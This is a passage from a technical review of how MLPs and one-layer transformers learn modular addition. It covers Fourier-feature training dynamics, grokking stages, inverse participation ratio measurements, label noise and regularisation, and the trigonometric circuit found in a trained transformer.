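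Three quantities then describe one frequency in one neuron: its amplitude α in the input table, its amplitude β in the output table, and its misalignment D = 2φ − ψ, where φ is the input phase and ψ the output phase. They change approximately as follows:

dα/dt = 2p · αβ · cos D

dβ/dt = p · α² · cos D

dD/dt = −p · (4β − α²/β) · sin D

If D is zero, the phases match and both amplitudes grow at the fastest rate. If D is more than 90 degrees, the amplitudes shrink until D falls below 90 degrees. With equal starting amplitudes, the third equation moves D towards zero, and larger amplitudes speed this up. Growth is faster than exponential because the relative growth rate rises with the amplitudes.

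A frequency with a small initial lead therefore ends up far ahead. Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron are both aligned, with output amplitudes of 1 and 0.8 in some small unit and input amplitudes √2 times as large. When the first output amplitude reaches 10, the second is about 2.9. When the first reaches 100, the second is only 3.8. The researchers call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

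Part of this account has been proved. If all frequencies in a neuron start with the same amplitude a, then with high probability the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate, in a time of order log p/(pa). In simulations, a larger starting amplitude also gave a frequency an advantage, but the theorem does not cover unequal amplitudes. A separate result is that in an infinitely wide network whose starting phases are uniformly distributed, the input phases stay uniformly distributed as the output phases align with them.

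This analysis also connects training to the maximum-margin theorem. While the weights are small, lowering the cross-entropy is approximately the same as raising the average margin, the quantity from which Morwani and colleagues derived single-frequency neurons. Early gradient descent therefore pushes neurons towards a single frequency even without the special penalty. The approximation fails once the weights become large, so it does not guarantee that training ends at the maximum margin.

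The Yale researchers also found that squaring networks often trained unstably, because a few well-aligned neurons outgrew the rest. ReLU networks trained reliably, but a neuron that started with a single frequency developed small components at three and five times that frequency in its input table, and at two and three times that frequency in its output table. The researchers proved that, for very large p, the push a gradient step gives to the component at r times the original frequency falls off roughly as 1/r².

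They studied grokking in a separate run, with 75% of the pairs for training and strong weight decay, and described three stages:

1. In the first 2,200 steps or so, the network memorises the training pairs. Test accuracy reaches about 70%, but only because a shared input table gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same logits. The network gets every test pair wrong if its mirror image is not in the training set. Each neuron already favours one frequency, with noise at the others.
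2. Until about step 10,000, the weights keep growing while weight decay removes the weaker frequencies. Test loss drops sharply.
3. The training loss is then so low that weight decay dominates. The weights shrink, and test accuracy slowly approaches 100%.

These stages are observations from training, and no theorem covers them. But they show that memorisation in this network does not resemble the lookup construction, because the waves begin to form before the network generalises.

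### Waves from the statistics of the training data

The Yale analysis writes the weights as waves from the start and then shows that the waves separate. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) instead derives the waves from the training data. It assumes an MLP with separate input tables, cross-entropy loss, ordinary weight decay, small random starting weights, and an activation that is smooth near zero, with a squared term there.

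Knowing only that a = 3 gives no information about the answer, because b can be anything and all p answers are equally likely. The simplest terms in the gradient therefore cancel. The leading remaining term depends on the joint statistics of b and the answer given a. When a = 3, the answer is always b shifted by 3, and every other value of a gives a different shift.

One can write each shift as a matrix. Shifting by 3 and then by 5 has the same effect as shifting by 5 and then by 3, so all these matrices share a set of eigenvectors, patterns that a shift only multiplies by a number. If F is such a pattern for a shift of one step, then

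F(y + 1) = ω · F(y)

Since p steps lead back to the start, ωᵖ must equal 1, and the only patterns that satisfy this are the waves of the Fourier transform. Written in terms of these waves, the training equations separate by frequency. For one neuron and one nonzero frequency, the equation for the first input table is approximately

dû/dt = C · ŵ · v̂* − λû

where C is a positive constant, λ is the strength of weight decay, and the star marks the complex conjugate, which reverses the phase. The other two tables have similar equations. A frequency can therefore grow in one table only if the other two contain it as well.

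Weight decay sets a threshold in these equations, so a neuron whose initial weights are too small or badly aligned shrinks to zero. In the remaining neurons, the frequency that grows fastest comes to dominate, and the output phase approaches the sum of the input phases. The same pattern appeared in experiments with p = 113, 2,000 neurons and 10% random training labels, where most neurons faded and the ones that grew were concentrated on one frequency.

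The gradients predicted by the simplified equations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the real gradients in training. In a small test with p = 7 and 50 neurons, about half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of these. Guessing would be right a third of the time, since there are only three possible frequencies when p = 7.

The role of the squared term explains some differences between activations. Tanh has no squared term in its Taylor expansion at zero, and networks with tanh generalised poorly, while squaring and ReLU networks generalised well. The proof does not cover ReLU because ReLU has a kink at zero.

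XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, which compares two numbers bit by bit, is a stronger test because the method predicts something other than waves. The shared eigenvectors for XOR are patterns of +1 and −1 called the Hadamard basis, and trained neurons concentrated on single patterns from this basis. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* does not claim that the approximation holds throughout training, and its derivation covers only the dominant terms of the gradient.

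### What changes in a one-layer transformer

None of these theorems covers learned attention. The Yale analysis is the closest match to a transformer because it uses one input table for both numbers, as a transformer with constant attention does. The maximum-margin theorem does not fit even constant attention, because a network with a shared table cannot reach the theorem's maximum margin. In such a network, the false peaks at 2a and 2b raise some wrong answers above others, and neurons at other frequencies cannot cancel them.

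Learned attention violates a more basic assumption, that doubling all the weights multiplies every logit by a fixed factor. In a transformer, no such factor exists because doubling the weights also changes the attention scores, which changes how attention is split between a and b. Holding the attention pattern constant does not fully solve this because, apart from constant terms, doubling every matrix multiplies the output of the path through the neurons by 64 and that of the path that bypasses them by 16. The bypass is weak in the trained networks described earlier, so this second problem is probably minor.

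The trained embedding matters more. In the theorems, each neuron has its own input table and can change independently. In a transformer, all neurons read from the same embedding matrix, so a change that strengthens a frequency for one neuron also affects the others. Weight decay also acts on the separate matrices instead of their product. The prediction that every frequency appears depends on assumptions that no longer hold, and networks with trained embeddings use fewer frequencies.

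Mohamadi and colleagues come closest to a result about transformers, but their theorems concern how many training pairs a squaring MLP needs. Early in training, a network's weights barely move, and it behaves like a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. With one-hot inputs and random starting weights, such a method treats the addition table like any reshuffled version of it. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that the method must train on a constant fraction of all pairs to reach a low squared error, though a high squared error does not always mean wrong answers.

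Later in training, the weights move further and the kernel changes. For networks with bounded weights and a large enough margin, the number of training pairs needed grows only about as fast as p^(5/3). Mohamadi and colleagues used twice p^(5/3) pairs in their experiments, or about 5,300 of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113. These bounds apply to accuracy on new pairs and do not determine what form the weights take.

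The symmetry argument also applies, with small changes, to a one-layer transformer, but the rest of the proof does not, because researchers do not know whether training with AdamW starts out like a kernel method, as training with gradient descent does. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore measured the kernel in one-layer transformers with p = 113, 233 and 313. As in their MLPs, it changed very little until the network had fitted its training set, then changed drastically. The two architectures begin to learn features at a similar point in training, but this measurement cannot show which features they learn.

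## Trained MLPs measured against the formula

Gromov trained MLPs on about half of all pairs, some with plain gradient descent and some with AdamW, and compared their weights with the periodic solution. With both methods, the neurons' tables became approximately periodic, at the frequencies in the formula. When a network had more neurons than there are distinct frequencies, several neurons learned the same frequency with different phases.

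Gromov also checked the phase rule by computing the difference between each neuron's output phase and the sum of its input phases. The differences clustered tightly around zero, whereas unrelated phases would give differences spread evenly around the circle. The cluster was narrower with AdamW than with gradient descent, so the AdamW networks came closer to the formula.

The trained phases cancelled unwanted waves better than the formula's random ones. For p = 97, Gromov took the logit for the answer 6 in a trained network and in one built from the formula, and applied a Fourier transform to it over all input pairs. Both networks had strong peaks for a + b = 6. The built network also had weak peaks for 2a = 6, 2b = 6 and a − b = 6, because random phases cancel the corresponding waves only in part. The network trained with gradient descent did not have these weak peaks, because training adjusts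 the phases of different neurons to one another.

### The inverse participation ratio

To measure periodicity across a whole layer, Gromov borrowed a score from physics, the inverse participation ratio (IPR). For a table f with Fourier coefficients f̂(ν), it is

IPR = Σ |f̂(ν)|⁴ / (Σ |f̂(ν)|²)²

This is the same as taking each coefficient's share of the total power, squaring the shares and adding them up:

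- All the power in one coefficient: 1² = 1.
- The power split evenly over four coefficients: 4 × (¼)² = ¼.

An even split over all 97 coefficients gives about 0.01. (The usual complex transform lists a cosine of frequency k twice, at k and at p − k, so a perfect cosine scores ½ unless one counts the two together.)

Gromov tracked the average IPR of a network during training with AdamW. It rose slowly from the start and faster once test accuracy began to rise sharply. It kept rising after test accuracy had reached 100%, then levelled off below the value for the formula. Gromov attributed the gap to remaining noise in the weights, and found that more data and longer training reduced it.

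The IPR ignores phases, so a neuron whose phases don't fit the phase rule can score as high as one whose phases do. It also measures each table separately, so it doesn't show whether a neuron's three tables share a frequency. A lower score can come from noise or from a clean wave that isn't a cosine. For example, a perfect square wave has 81% of its power at its main frequency, and its IPR is two thirds that of a cosine.

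### Training on wrong answers

*To grok or not to grok*, which Gromov wrote with Darshil Doshi and two others, used the IPR to find out what individual neurons contribute. Most of its experiments used a squaring MLP with 500 neurons and p = 97. In the main experiments, the researchers trained on half of all pairs, about 4,700, after replacing 35% of the answers with random numbers. Since the random answers follow no rule, a network can fit them only by memorising them.

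Without any regularisation, the network reproduced nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and still got nearly every test pair right. The researchers scored each neuron by the average IPR of its three tables, and the scores fell into a high group and a low group. They hypothesised that the periodic neurons in the high group compute the sum and the others store the wrong answers.

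They tested it by deleting neurons one at a time. When they deleted the neurons with the lowest IPR first, the network gradually stopped reproducing the wrong answers but stayed accurate on test pairs and on correctly labelled training pairs. Its overall training accuracy settled near 65%, the share of training answers they had not changed. When they deleted the neurons with the highest IPR first, test accuracy fell, and the network kept reproducing wrong answers for longer than right ones. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between weights and cosines, because it links the neurons that look like the formula to accuracy on new pairs.

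In a network trained with moderate weight decay, deleting the periodic neurons raised accuracy on the wrong answers. The low-IPR neurons had stored some wrong answers that the full network did not give, because there the periodic neurons outweighed the low-IPR ones.

The two groups are less distinct when measured by loss instead of accuracy. With little or no weight decay, the low-IPR neurons also help cancel the periodic neurons' leftover waves. With strong weight decay, the periodic neurons develop weaker secondary frequencies that cancel these waves instead, much like the double-frequency waves that Yip and colleagues found in a transformer. Some departures from the formula therefore improve the network's output.

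Whole neurons are harder to sort in ReLU networks trained with even more wrong answers. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* trained MLPs with p = 113 on half of all pairs, with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. The researchers found the strongest frequency in each neuron's output table, then split the trained network in two. The first network kept only that frequency in all three of each neuron's tables, and the second contained everything else. The first had near-perfect test accuracy even at 80% wrong answers, while the second mainly reproduced the memorised ones. Dividing the network by whole neurons improved test accuracy by less. A single ReLU neuron can evidently hold both a wave that fits the formula and memorised answers, so a middling IPR may indicate a mixture.

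### Regularisation

The researchers behind *To grok or not to grok* then varied the strength of weight decay, with the same share of wrong answers:

| Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 100% | near 100% | a high-IPR and a low-IPR group |
| 5 | between 70% and 90% | near 100% | more of them with high IPR |
| 15 | about 65% | 100% | almost all with high IPR |
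| 20 | guessing | guessing | weights close to zero |

At a weight decay of 15, the network gave the correct answer even for mislabeled training pairs. At 20, it learned to do this, then lost the ability as its weights kept shrinking. The researchers did not see this collapse in ReLU networks.

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also increased the share of periodic neurons. The researchers' explanation is that a periodic solution can lose a few neurons because it has several at each frequency, while a memorised answer has no such redundancy. With very heavy dropout, the network could neither generalise nor memorise everything.

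BatchNorm rescales each neuron's activations over a batch of examples and multiplies them by a learned weight. With BatchNorm, by contrast, the low-IPR neurons remained, but their learned weights were smaller than those of the periodic neurons, so they had less influence on the answer. The network trained on batches of 64 examples, and small batches helped even without BatchNorm, so the improvement was not due to BatchNorm alone.

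These networks used a squared-error loss. With the more usual cross-entropy, the researchers needed much more regularisation to get similar results. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* gives a clear example with a GELU network trained with cross-entropy on data in which 10% of the answers were wrong. Without weight decay, the network fitted the whole training set and had a test accuracy of 0%. With a little weight decay, it fitted nearly all the training answers, right and wrong, and also generalised. With five times as much, it generalised and stopped fitting the wrong answers. The most periodic neurons grew almost entirely because of the correctly labelled pairs.

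### Square waves in ReLU networks

A high IPR shows that one frequency dominates a table but does not determine the exact shape of the wave. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (March 2026) examined that shape in ReLU MLPs with p = 97 and 256 neurons, trained on 30% of the pairs with cross-entropy and strong weight decay. About 233 neurons became strongly periodic, and deleting the others changed accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points.

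The periodic neurons matched the formula in frequency and phase. All three tables of each neuron had the same main frequency, and the correlation between the output phase and the sum of the input phases was 0.999. But the input tables were flat at the top and bottom, with intermediate values only where the wave changed sign. On average, 68% of a ReLU neuron's input weights were close to its high or low level. A pure cosine would give about 30%. Networks with squared activations had 27%, excluding neurons with near-zero weights.

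The waves were not perfectly square either. A perfect square wave contains a wave at three times its main frequency, one third as high as the main wave, and another at five times the frequency, one fifth as high. In wide trained networks, these ratios were only about 0.22 and 0.07. If a table departed from a cosine in no other way, the main frequency would still account for about 95% of its variation, so "flattened cosine" is as good a description as "square wave". The study's statistical test compares periodic neurons with non-periodic ones and does not directly test which of the two shapes fits better.

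The study also tested how much of the network's ability lies in the frequencies and phases alone. It read the main frequency and the three phases from each trained neuron, then replaced every table with an ideal wave of height 1 and set the biases to zero. One idealised model had cosine inputs and the other had square-wave inputs, and both had cosine outputs. These are the accuracies on held-out pairs, averaged over 15 runs:

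| Source of the frequencies and phases | Trained network | Cosine inputs | Square-wave inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training, all answers correct | 99.98% | 99.96% | 99.92% |
| End of training, 30% wrong answers | 0.40% | 94.3% | 95.8% |
| Training set just fitted, all answers correct | 0.00% | 81.0% | 85.2% |
| Training set just fitted, 30% wrong answers | 0.10% | 61.4% | 67.6% |

In the first row, both shapes work and the cosine is very slightly more accurate, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the square wave for a fully trained network. Square waves do better only when the frequencies and phases come from a noisy or half-trained network.

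The third row is more surprising. While the 2026 networks were overfitting their training data, the strongest frequencies and phases of their ReLU neurons were enough for an accuracy of 85%, whereas the same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1%. Gromov had reported that periodic structure does not form at this stage, and the periodicity scores also showed none. No ReLU neuron passed the threshold, and the average score was about what random weights would give. A low periodicity score therefore does not prove that the frequencies and phases in the formula are missing.

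But much of that 85% comes from the cleaning-up. When the idealised model kept the network's own wave heights and biases, it was 55% accurate at this stage with square waves and 45% with cosines. The network had roughly the right frequencies and phases long before its weights could produce correct answers from them.

### What survives a change of activation

Square waves suit ReLU because they let a neuron work like an AND gate. If each input wave is either +1 or −1, the preactivation is 2, 0 or −2, and ReLU outputs zero for all but the 2. The neuron is therefore active only when both inputs fall in the high half of its wave, which happens for about a quarter of all pairs. In the hand-built networks, square-wave inputs beat cosines with ReLU but not with squaring, which turns both 2 and −2 into 4. This may be why training flattens the waves, but no one has derived the flattening from the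 training dynamics of these networks.

Flattening may also depend on the set-up. The ReLU networks in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, which learned almost perfect cosines, had a shared input table and a modulus of 23, and were trained on every pair without weight decay. The flattened waves appeared in networks with separate tables, trained on 30% of the pairs with strong weight decay. They appeared at every modulus tested between 61 and 149, so the exact modulus matters little in that range. The two studies do not show which of the other differences is responsible.

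The formula's frequencies and phases are more robust than its cosines. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, the phase rule held almost exactly for periodic neurons with ReLU, GELU, SiLU (another smooth relative of ReLU) and squaring. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* took networks already trained on wrong answers and replaced their ReLU with either squaring or a mirror-image ReLU that keeps only negative values. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved, and the networks reproduced fewer of the wrong answers. Thus, unlike the part that computes sums, the memorised part depended on the exact activation.

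Tanh networks are an exception and do not follow the formula. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, they reached 99.6% accuracy on held-out pairs, and 251 of their 256 neurons were periodic, more than with ReLU. But the output phase often differed from the sum of the input phases by half a turn, and the idealised models scored below 1%, no better than guessing. The trained networks would still do very well on the IPR.

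The formula describes the weights of an MLP with squared activations fairly closely. For a ReLU MLP, it reliably gives each neuron's main frequency and the relation between its phases, but not always the individual weights, so a fair test of a ReLU transformer can require only that the main frequencies and phase relations match.

### Periodic embeddings in transformers

*To grok or not to grok* also hypothesised that any network that generalises on this task despite wrong answers in its training data, whatever its architecture, would work in two steps. The input layer would turn the numbers into waves, and the remaining layers would combine the waves by trigonometry. Only the first step would be the same in every architecture. The researchers tested this on one-layer ReLU transformers with 128-dimensional embeddings and on three-layer ReLU MLPs.

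For the transformers, the researchers reported the IPR only of the embedding, not of the attention matrices, the hidden neurons' weights or the unembedding. Each of the embedding's 128 rows has one entry per number, and they scored each row. Stronger weight decay raised the scores, and the transformers generalised more and memorised less, as the MLPs had. More attention heads also raised the scores. Weight tying, which makes the embedding and unembedding share their weights, lowered them, and extra layers made no difference. The researchers did not repeat the deletion test on the transformers, so the link between periodicity and generalisation there is only a correlation.

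Other results from the squaring MLP did not carry over:

- Dropout mostly left the larger architectures unable to learn the task. In transformers, a small amount raised the embedding's average IPR while the network still memorised wrong answers, and probabilities above 0.1 did not help.
- Only weight decay made these architectures ignore the wrong answers completely.
- In three-layer MLPs with BatchNorm, the high-IPR weights were near the output instead of the input. The input layer's scores had no strong correlation with the BatchNorm weights next to it.

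The last result is awkward for the hypothesis, which places the periodic weights in the input layer of every network.

The IPR of an embedding row is also harder to interpret than that of an MLP neuron, because rotating the residual stream can mix the rows without changing what a transformer computes. An embedding with four equally strong frequencies could have rows that each contain one frequency and score 1, or rows that each contain all four and score about ¼. A high score is therefore good evidence of a wave, but a low score is only weak evidence against one. The real counterpart of an MLP neuron's input table is the composed table gᵢⱼ, which the researchers did not measure. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports that its frequency filter can be extended to a transformer, which suggests that dominant frequencies matter there too.

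The embedding also limits the shape of the waves. Every composed table is a weighted sum of embedding rows, so it can contain only the embedding's frequencies. A transformer neuron can flatten its wave as ReLU MLPs do only if the embedding also contains three times the neuron's main frequency. An embedding with only a few frequencies may well lack that multiple, and the neuron's wave then has to stay closer to a cosine than the waves in a ReLU MLP.

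## A one-layer transformer taken apart

A transformer's embedding determines which frequencies the rest of the network can use, but not how the attention heads and neurons combine them. Nanda and colleagues worked out how the heads and neurons combine them in one trained network, then ran coarser checks on others.

They trained their main network, with four heads and 512 neurons, on about 3,830 pairs, 30% of the total for p = 113. They used cross-entropy loss and AdamW with a weight decay of 1, and each of the 40,000 training steps used the whole training set. The network soon fitted the training pairs, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 steps.

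### The Fourier multiplication algorithm

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds numbers by adding angles. For each of a few frequencies k, with θ = 2πk/113, the algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos θa and sin θa, and b into cos θb and sin θb. These are the coordinates of two points on a circle, at the angles θa and θb.
2. The attention layer and the MLP multiply these values and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle.
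3. The neuron-logit map W_L compares the summed angle with the angle θc of each candidate answer c.
4. W_L also adds up the results for all the frequencies, which gives the logits.

Step 2 uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos θ(a + b) = cos θa · cos θb − sin θa · sin θb

sin θ(a + b) = sin θa · cos θb + cos θa · sin θb

Step 3 uses a third:

cos θ(a + b − c) = cos θ(a + b) · cos θc + sin θ(a + b) · sin θc

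The wrap-around at 113 needs no separate operation, because 113 rotations by θ make k full turns of the circle. Only step 2 needs a nonlinear operation. Step 1 is a table look-up, and steps 3 and 4 multiply by fixed numbers and add.

Nanda and colleagues called this Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues later named it Clock. It produces a sum of waves cos θ(a + b − c), the same waves that remain in Gromov's MLP once the random ones cancel. The two accounts can therefore differ only in how the network computes the wave in a + b.

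### Waves from the embedding to the logits

The main network's embedding has noticeable amplitude at only six of the 56 frequencies. The later layers make significant use of five of these, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

W_L could have a rank of up to 113, but Nanda and colleagues found that ten directions are enough to describe it, a cosine and a sine in c for each key frequency. The remainder's norm is less than 0.55% of W_L's.

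They then measured what the neurons supply along each of these directions. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were

44.6 · cos θa · cos θb − 43.6 · sin θa · sin θb

The identity in step 2 requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. The expression can be rewritten as 44.1 · cos θ(a + b) + 0.5 · cos θ(a − b). By the same calculation, the unwanted wave in a − b has at most 4% of the amplitude of the useful wave in a + b at each of the five frequencies. A single wave in a + b explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance along each direction.

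The logits also fit the algorithm. A sum of five cosines, with one fitted coefficient each, explained 95% of the variance in the 113³ (about 1.44 million) logits. Replacing the real logits with this sum lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the network did not need the other 5%. But a close fit to the logits is weak evidence about step 2, because any network that outputs a sum of these cosines will show it, including an MLP built from Gromov's formula.

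### Neurons and ablations

To examine step 2, Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of one key frequency. The polynomial consists of a constant, the four waves cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb, and the four products of a wave in a with a wave in b. It explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%).

They sorted the 433 neurons by frequency and looked at each group's output weights. The output weights of the 44 neurons at frequency 14, for example, consist almost entirely of the cosine and sine of that frequency.

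An ablation removes or replaces part of a trained network to see whether the network depended on it. Before any ablation, the network's loss is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Giving all 113 answers the same probability would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the trained network | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their fitted polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies in the activations | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
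| Keep only the part of the activations along W_L's ten directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the part of the activations along those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the sigmoid in the attention heads with a straight line | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete the attention heads' output | 24.3 |
| Delete the path that bypasses the attention heads | 19.1 |

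Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

The small improvements in the table hardly change the network's behaviour, because at a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ it already gives the right answer a probability of about 99.99998%. They do show that the deleted parts were noise. The rise in loss to 5.27 is stronger evidence, because without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing.

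The last two rows are weaker evidence about the algorithm than the size of their effects suggests. Without the heads' output, neither a nor b reaches the "=" position, so any one-layer transformer of this design would fail. The path around the heads carries only the fixed vector at "=", which is the same for every pair, so it acts as a bias for the neurons. The network evidently depends on this constant, whereas Gromov's formula has no bias.

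### What the four heads do

The attention patterns are waves as well. In each head, the weight on a is close to

½ + γ · [cos(θa + φ) − cos(θb + φ)]

with one frequency and its own constants γ and φ. This explains between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance in the four heads. The frequency is 35 in head 0, 42 in heads 1 and 3, and 52 in head 2. The pattern has this form because each head's score table is nearly a pure wave and the sigmoid is close to a straight line over most of the range that the scores cover.

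Heads 1 and 3 have almost the same output table g, which contains all five key frequencies, but their attention patterns are mirror images. When head 1 puts the weight α on a, head 3 puts about 1 − α on it. Together they contribute

α · g(a) + (1 − α) · g(b) + (1 − α) · g(a) + α · g(b) = g(a) + g(b)

The attention weight drops out, so the pair acts like two heads with constant attention, even though each head's attention varies strongly with the input. The pair is therefore like the input side of an MLP with a shared table. Nanda and colleagues concluded that these heads only amplify the embedding, and speculated that this incurs a smaller weight decay penalty than learning a larger embedding.

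Heads 0 and 2 work differently. Each one outputs almost nothing but its own frequency, 35 or 52, and multiplies that wave by an attention weight of the same frequency. In the notation used earlier for learned attention, this is the product of δⱼ(a, b) and gᵢⱼ(a) − gᵢⱼ(b). If the two waves have the phases φ and φ + η, the product is, up to a constant factor,

[cos(θa + φ) − cos(θb + φ)] · [cos(θa + φ + η) − cos(θb + φ + η)]

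The expanded product contains the term −cos(θ(a + b) + 2φ + η). A wave in a + b can therefore appear before the ReLU, which is impossible in an MLP with one hidden layer.

These measurements imply that the attention heads can do part of the multiplication in step 2 at frequencies 35 and 52. At 14, 41 and 42, no head forms a product that remains after the cancellation, so the ReLU must do nearly all of the multiplication, as in an MLP.

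### Degree 1 before the ReLU, degree 2 after it

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that most neurons in both one-layer MLPs and one-layer transformers are close to simple neurons, which contain only degree-1 waves and no products. This doesn't contradict the degree-2 fits, because they fitted the preactivations, while Nanda and colleagues fitted the activations, and the ReLU in between creates products.

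To see how, write A for θa + φ and B for θb + φ, and start from a preactivation of degree 1:

cos A + cos B = 2 · cos((A − B)/2) · cos((A + B)/2)

Split the ReLU into x/2 + |x|/2, as before. The first half leaves the degree-1 waves as they were, at half their height. The second half contains the absolute values of two cosines, and the absolute value of a cosine repeats twice as often as the cosine itself:

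|cos u| = (2/π) · (1 + ⅔ · cos 2u − …)

The half angles (A − B)/2 and (A + B)/2 thus become the full angles A − B and A + B. Multiplying everything out gives

ReLU(cos A + cos B) ≈ 0.41 + 0.50 · (cos A + cos B) + 0.27 · [cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)] + 0.09 · (cos 2A + cos 2B)

plus smaller terms. The bracket is the same as 2 · cos A · cos B, a degree-2 product. For a neuron of exactly this form, degree-1 waves alone explain 74% of the variance of the activation, and adding the products raises this to 96%. A perfectly simple neuron would therefore pass Nanda and colleagues' 85% threshold with a degree-2 fit and fail it with a degree-1 fit. The two results describe the same kind of neuron on either side of the ReLU.

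McCracken and colleagues write that the earlier work left these second-order waves unexplained. The expansion explains them in a single neuron, and Gromov derived the equivalent for a squaring neuron the same month Nanda and colleagues' paper appeared. McCracken and colleagues also say the earlier paper attributes the multiplication to attention, but that paper attributes it to both attention and the MLP.

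The two kinds of fit could still differ at frequencies 35 and 52, where heads 0 and 2 may put products into the preactivation. Fits to the activations cannot show whether the heads do this, because these fits have degree-2 terms in either case.

### Comparison with the MLP formula

Nanda and colleagues made the measurements in this table but did not compare their transformer with an MLP. The comparison and the verdicts are inferences from those measurements.

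| Property | Gromov's formula | Main transformer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weights | Cosines in c | Cosines and sines in c, with under 0.55% left over | Yes |
| Frequencies per neuron | One | Mainly one in 433 of 512 neurons | Mostly |
| Output frequency | Same as the input frequency | Same within each group of neurons | Yes |
| Output phase | Sum of the input phases | No figures for single neurons | Indirect evidence |
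| Number of frequencies | All | 5 of 56 | No |
| Source of the products | The activation function | ReLU, with help from two heads | Partly |
| Bias | None | A fixed vector that the network needs | No |

The logits give indirect evidence on phases. By the expansion above, a simple neuron produces strong waves in a alone, in b alone and in a − b. Yet the only large components in the logits are products of a wave in a and a wave in b, and these combine almost perfectly into waves in a + b. The other waves must therefore cancel between neurons, while the waves in a + b add up. This happens if each neuron's output phase follows from its input phases as in the formula. The phase rule is therefore likely to hold for the layer as a whole, but some neurons could still not follow it.

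The evidence for the input side is also less direct than for W_L, because the published measurements cover the embedding, the heads' output and the activations, but not the composed tables gᵢⱼ. These tables can contain only the embedding's six frequencies.

The 79 neurons below the threshold are harder to classify. Some may have only slightly too much variance at other frequencies. Nanda has described a group of neurons in this network that are active for every input and belong to no single frequency, but could not say what they are for. The ReLU leaves such a neuron's value unchanged, so the neuron cannot form products itself, but it might pass on products formed by the attention heads. The formula has no always-active neurons, because cos A + cos B is negative for half of all pairs.

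Numerically, the networks differ most in how many frequencies they use, but the transformer's five are enough to separate the answers. If each of the five had a height of 1, the correct answer would score 5. The best wrong answer, 16 steps away, would score 2.59, because frequencies 14, 35 and 42 are near their peaks there but 52 is negative. The gap of 2.41 is about 1,600 times the gap with a single frequency. Per unit of total height, the gap is about half of what all 56 frequencies would give, so the transformer is well short of the maximum-margin solution, though it classifies every pair correctly.

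Attention is probably not the reason the transformer learns only five frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that MLPs with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learned all the frequencies, but that adding a trainable embedding sharply reduced the number. They do not know why. It is therefore fairer to compare the transformer with an MLP that has an embedding, and by that comparison five frequencies is unremarkable.

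### How the waves formed

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies of the finished network, they could look for them earlier in training, using two measures. The restricted loss keeps only a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies in the logits, so it measures how well the algorithm works on its own. The excluded loss removes the key frequencies and is computed on the training pairs, so it measures how well the network can do by memorization.

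- **Memorisation, up to step 1,400.** The training loss and the excluded loss both fall. The restricted loss stays high, so the network does not yet use the waves.
- **Circuit formation, up to step 9,400.** The excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall. The network relies more and more on the waves, even for pairs it has memorised, but its test loss hardly changes.
- **Cleanup, up to step 14,000.** Weight decay removes the memorised answers, the total size of the weights drops sharply, and the test loss suddenly falls.

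The algorithm is thus in the weights well before test accuracy jumps. This agrees with the MLP studies that found frequencies and phases during memorisation, although the transformer result depends on choosing the frequencies with hindsight.

The amount of data also matters. The transformer did not generalise within 40,000 steps when trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs. It grokked with 30% to 50%, and with 60% or more it generalised with no delay between training and test accuracy.

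### Regularisation and the loss function

Gromov's squaring MLPs grokked under plain gradient descent without any regularisation, but Nanda and colleagues' transformers did not grok without it. In a run without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the network did not begin to form the algorithm. Dropout with a probability of 0.2 or 0.5 worked in place of weight decay in all three runs, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did.

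This difference may not be due to architecture alone, because the loss functions also differ. Gromov used squared error, whose gradient is zero once the logits match their targets. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others widens, so without regularisation the logits keep growing. Gromov also trained the network in the main example on 49% of the pairs, not 30%.

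Growing logits eventually cause a numerical fault that *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) calls Softmax Collapse. Calculating the loss involves adding up the exponentials of all the logits. If the correct logit is large enough, the other exponentials are too small to change the rounded sum. The loss then becomes exactly zero, and the correct answer no longer contributes to the gradient.

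Prieto and colleagues trained MLPs with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 40% of the pairs for p = 113. With ordinary cross-entropy and no weight decay, these MLPs also failed to generalise. When they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits, the MLPs grokked without regularisation, even though their weights grew substantially. They report that preventing softmax collapse has the same effect in one-layer transformers. Whether an MLP or a transformer generalises without regularisation can therefore depend on the loss.

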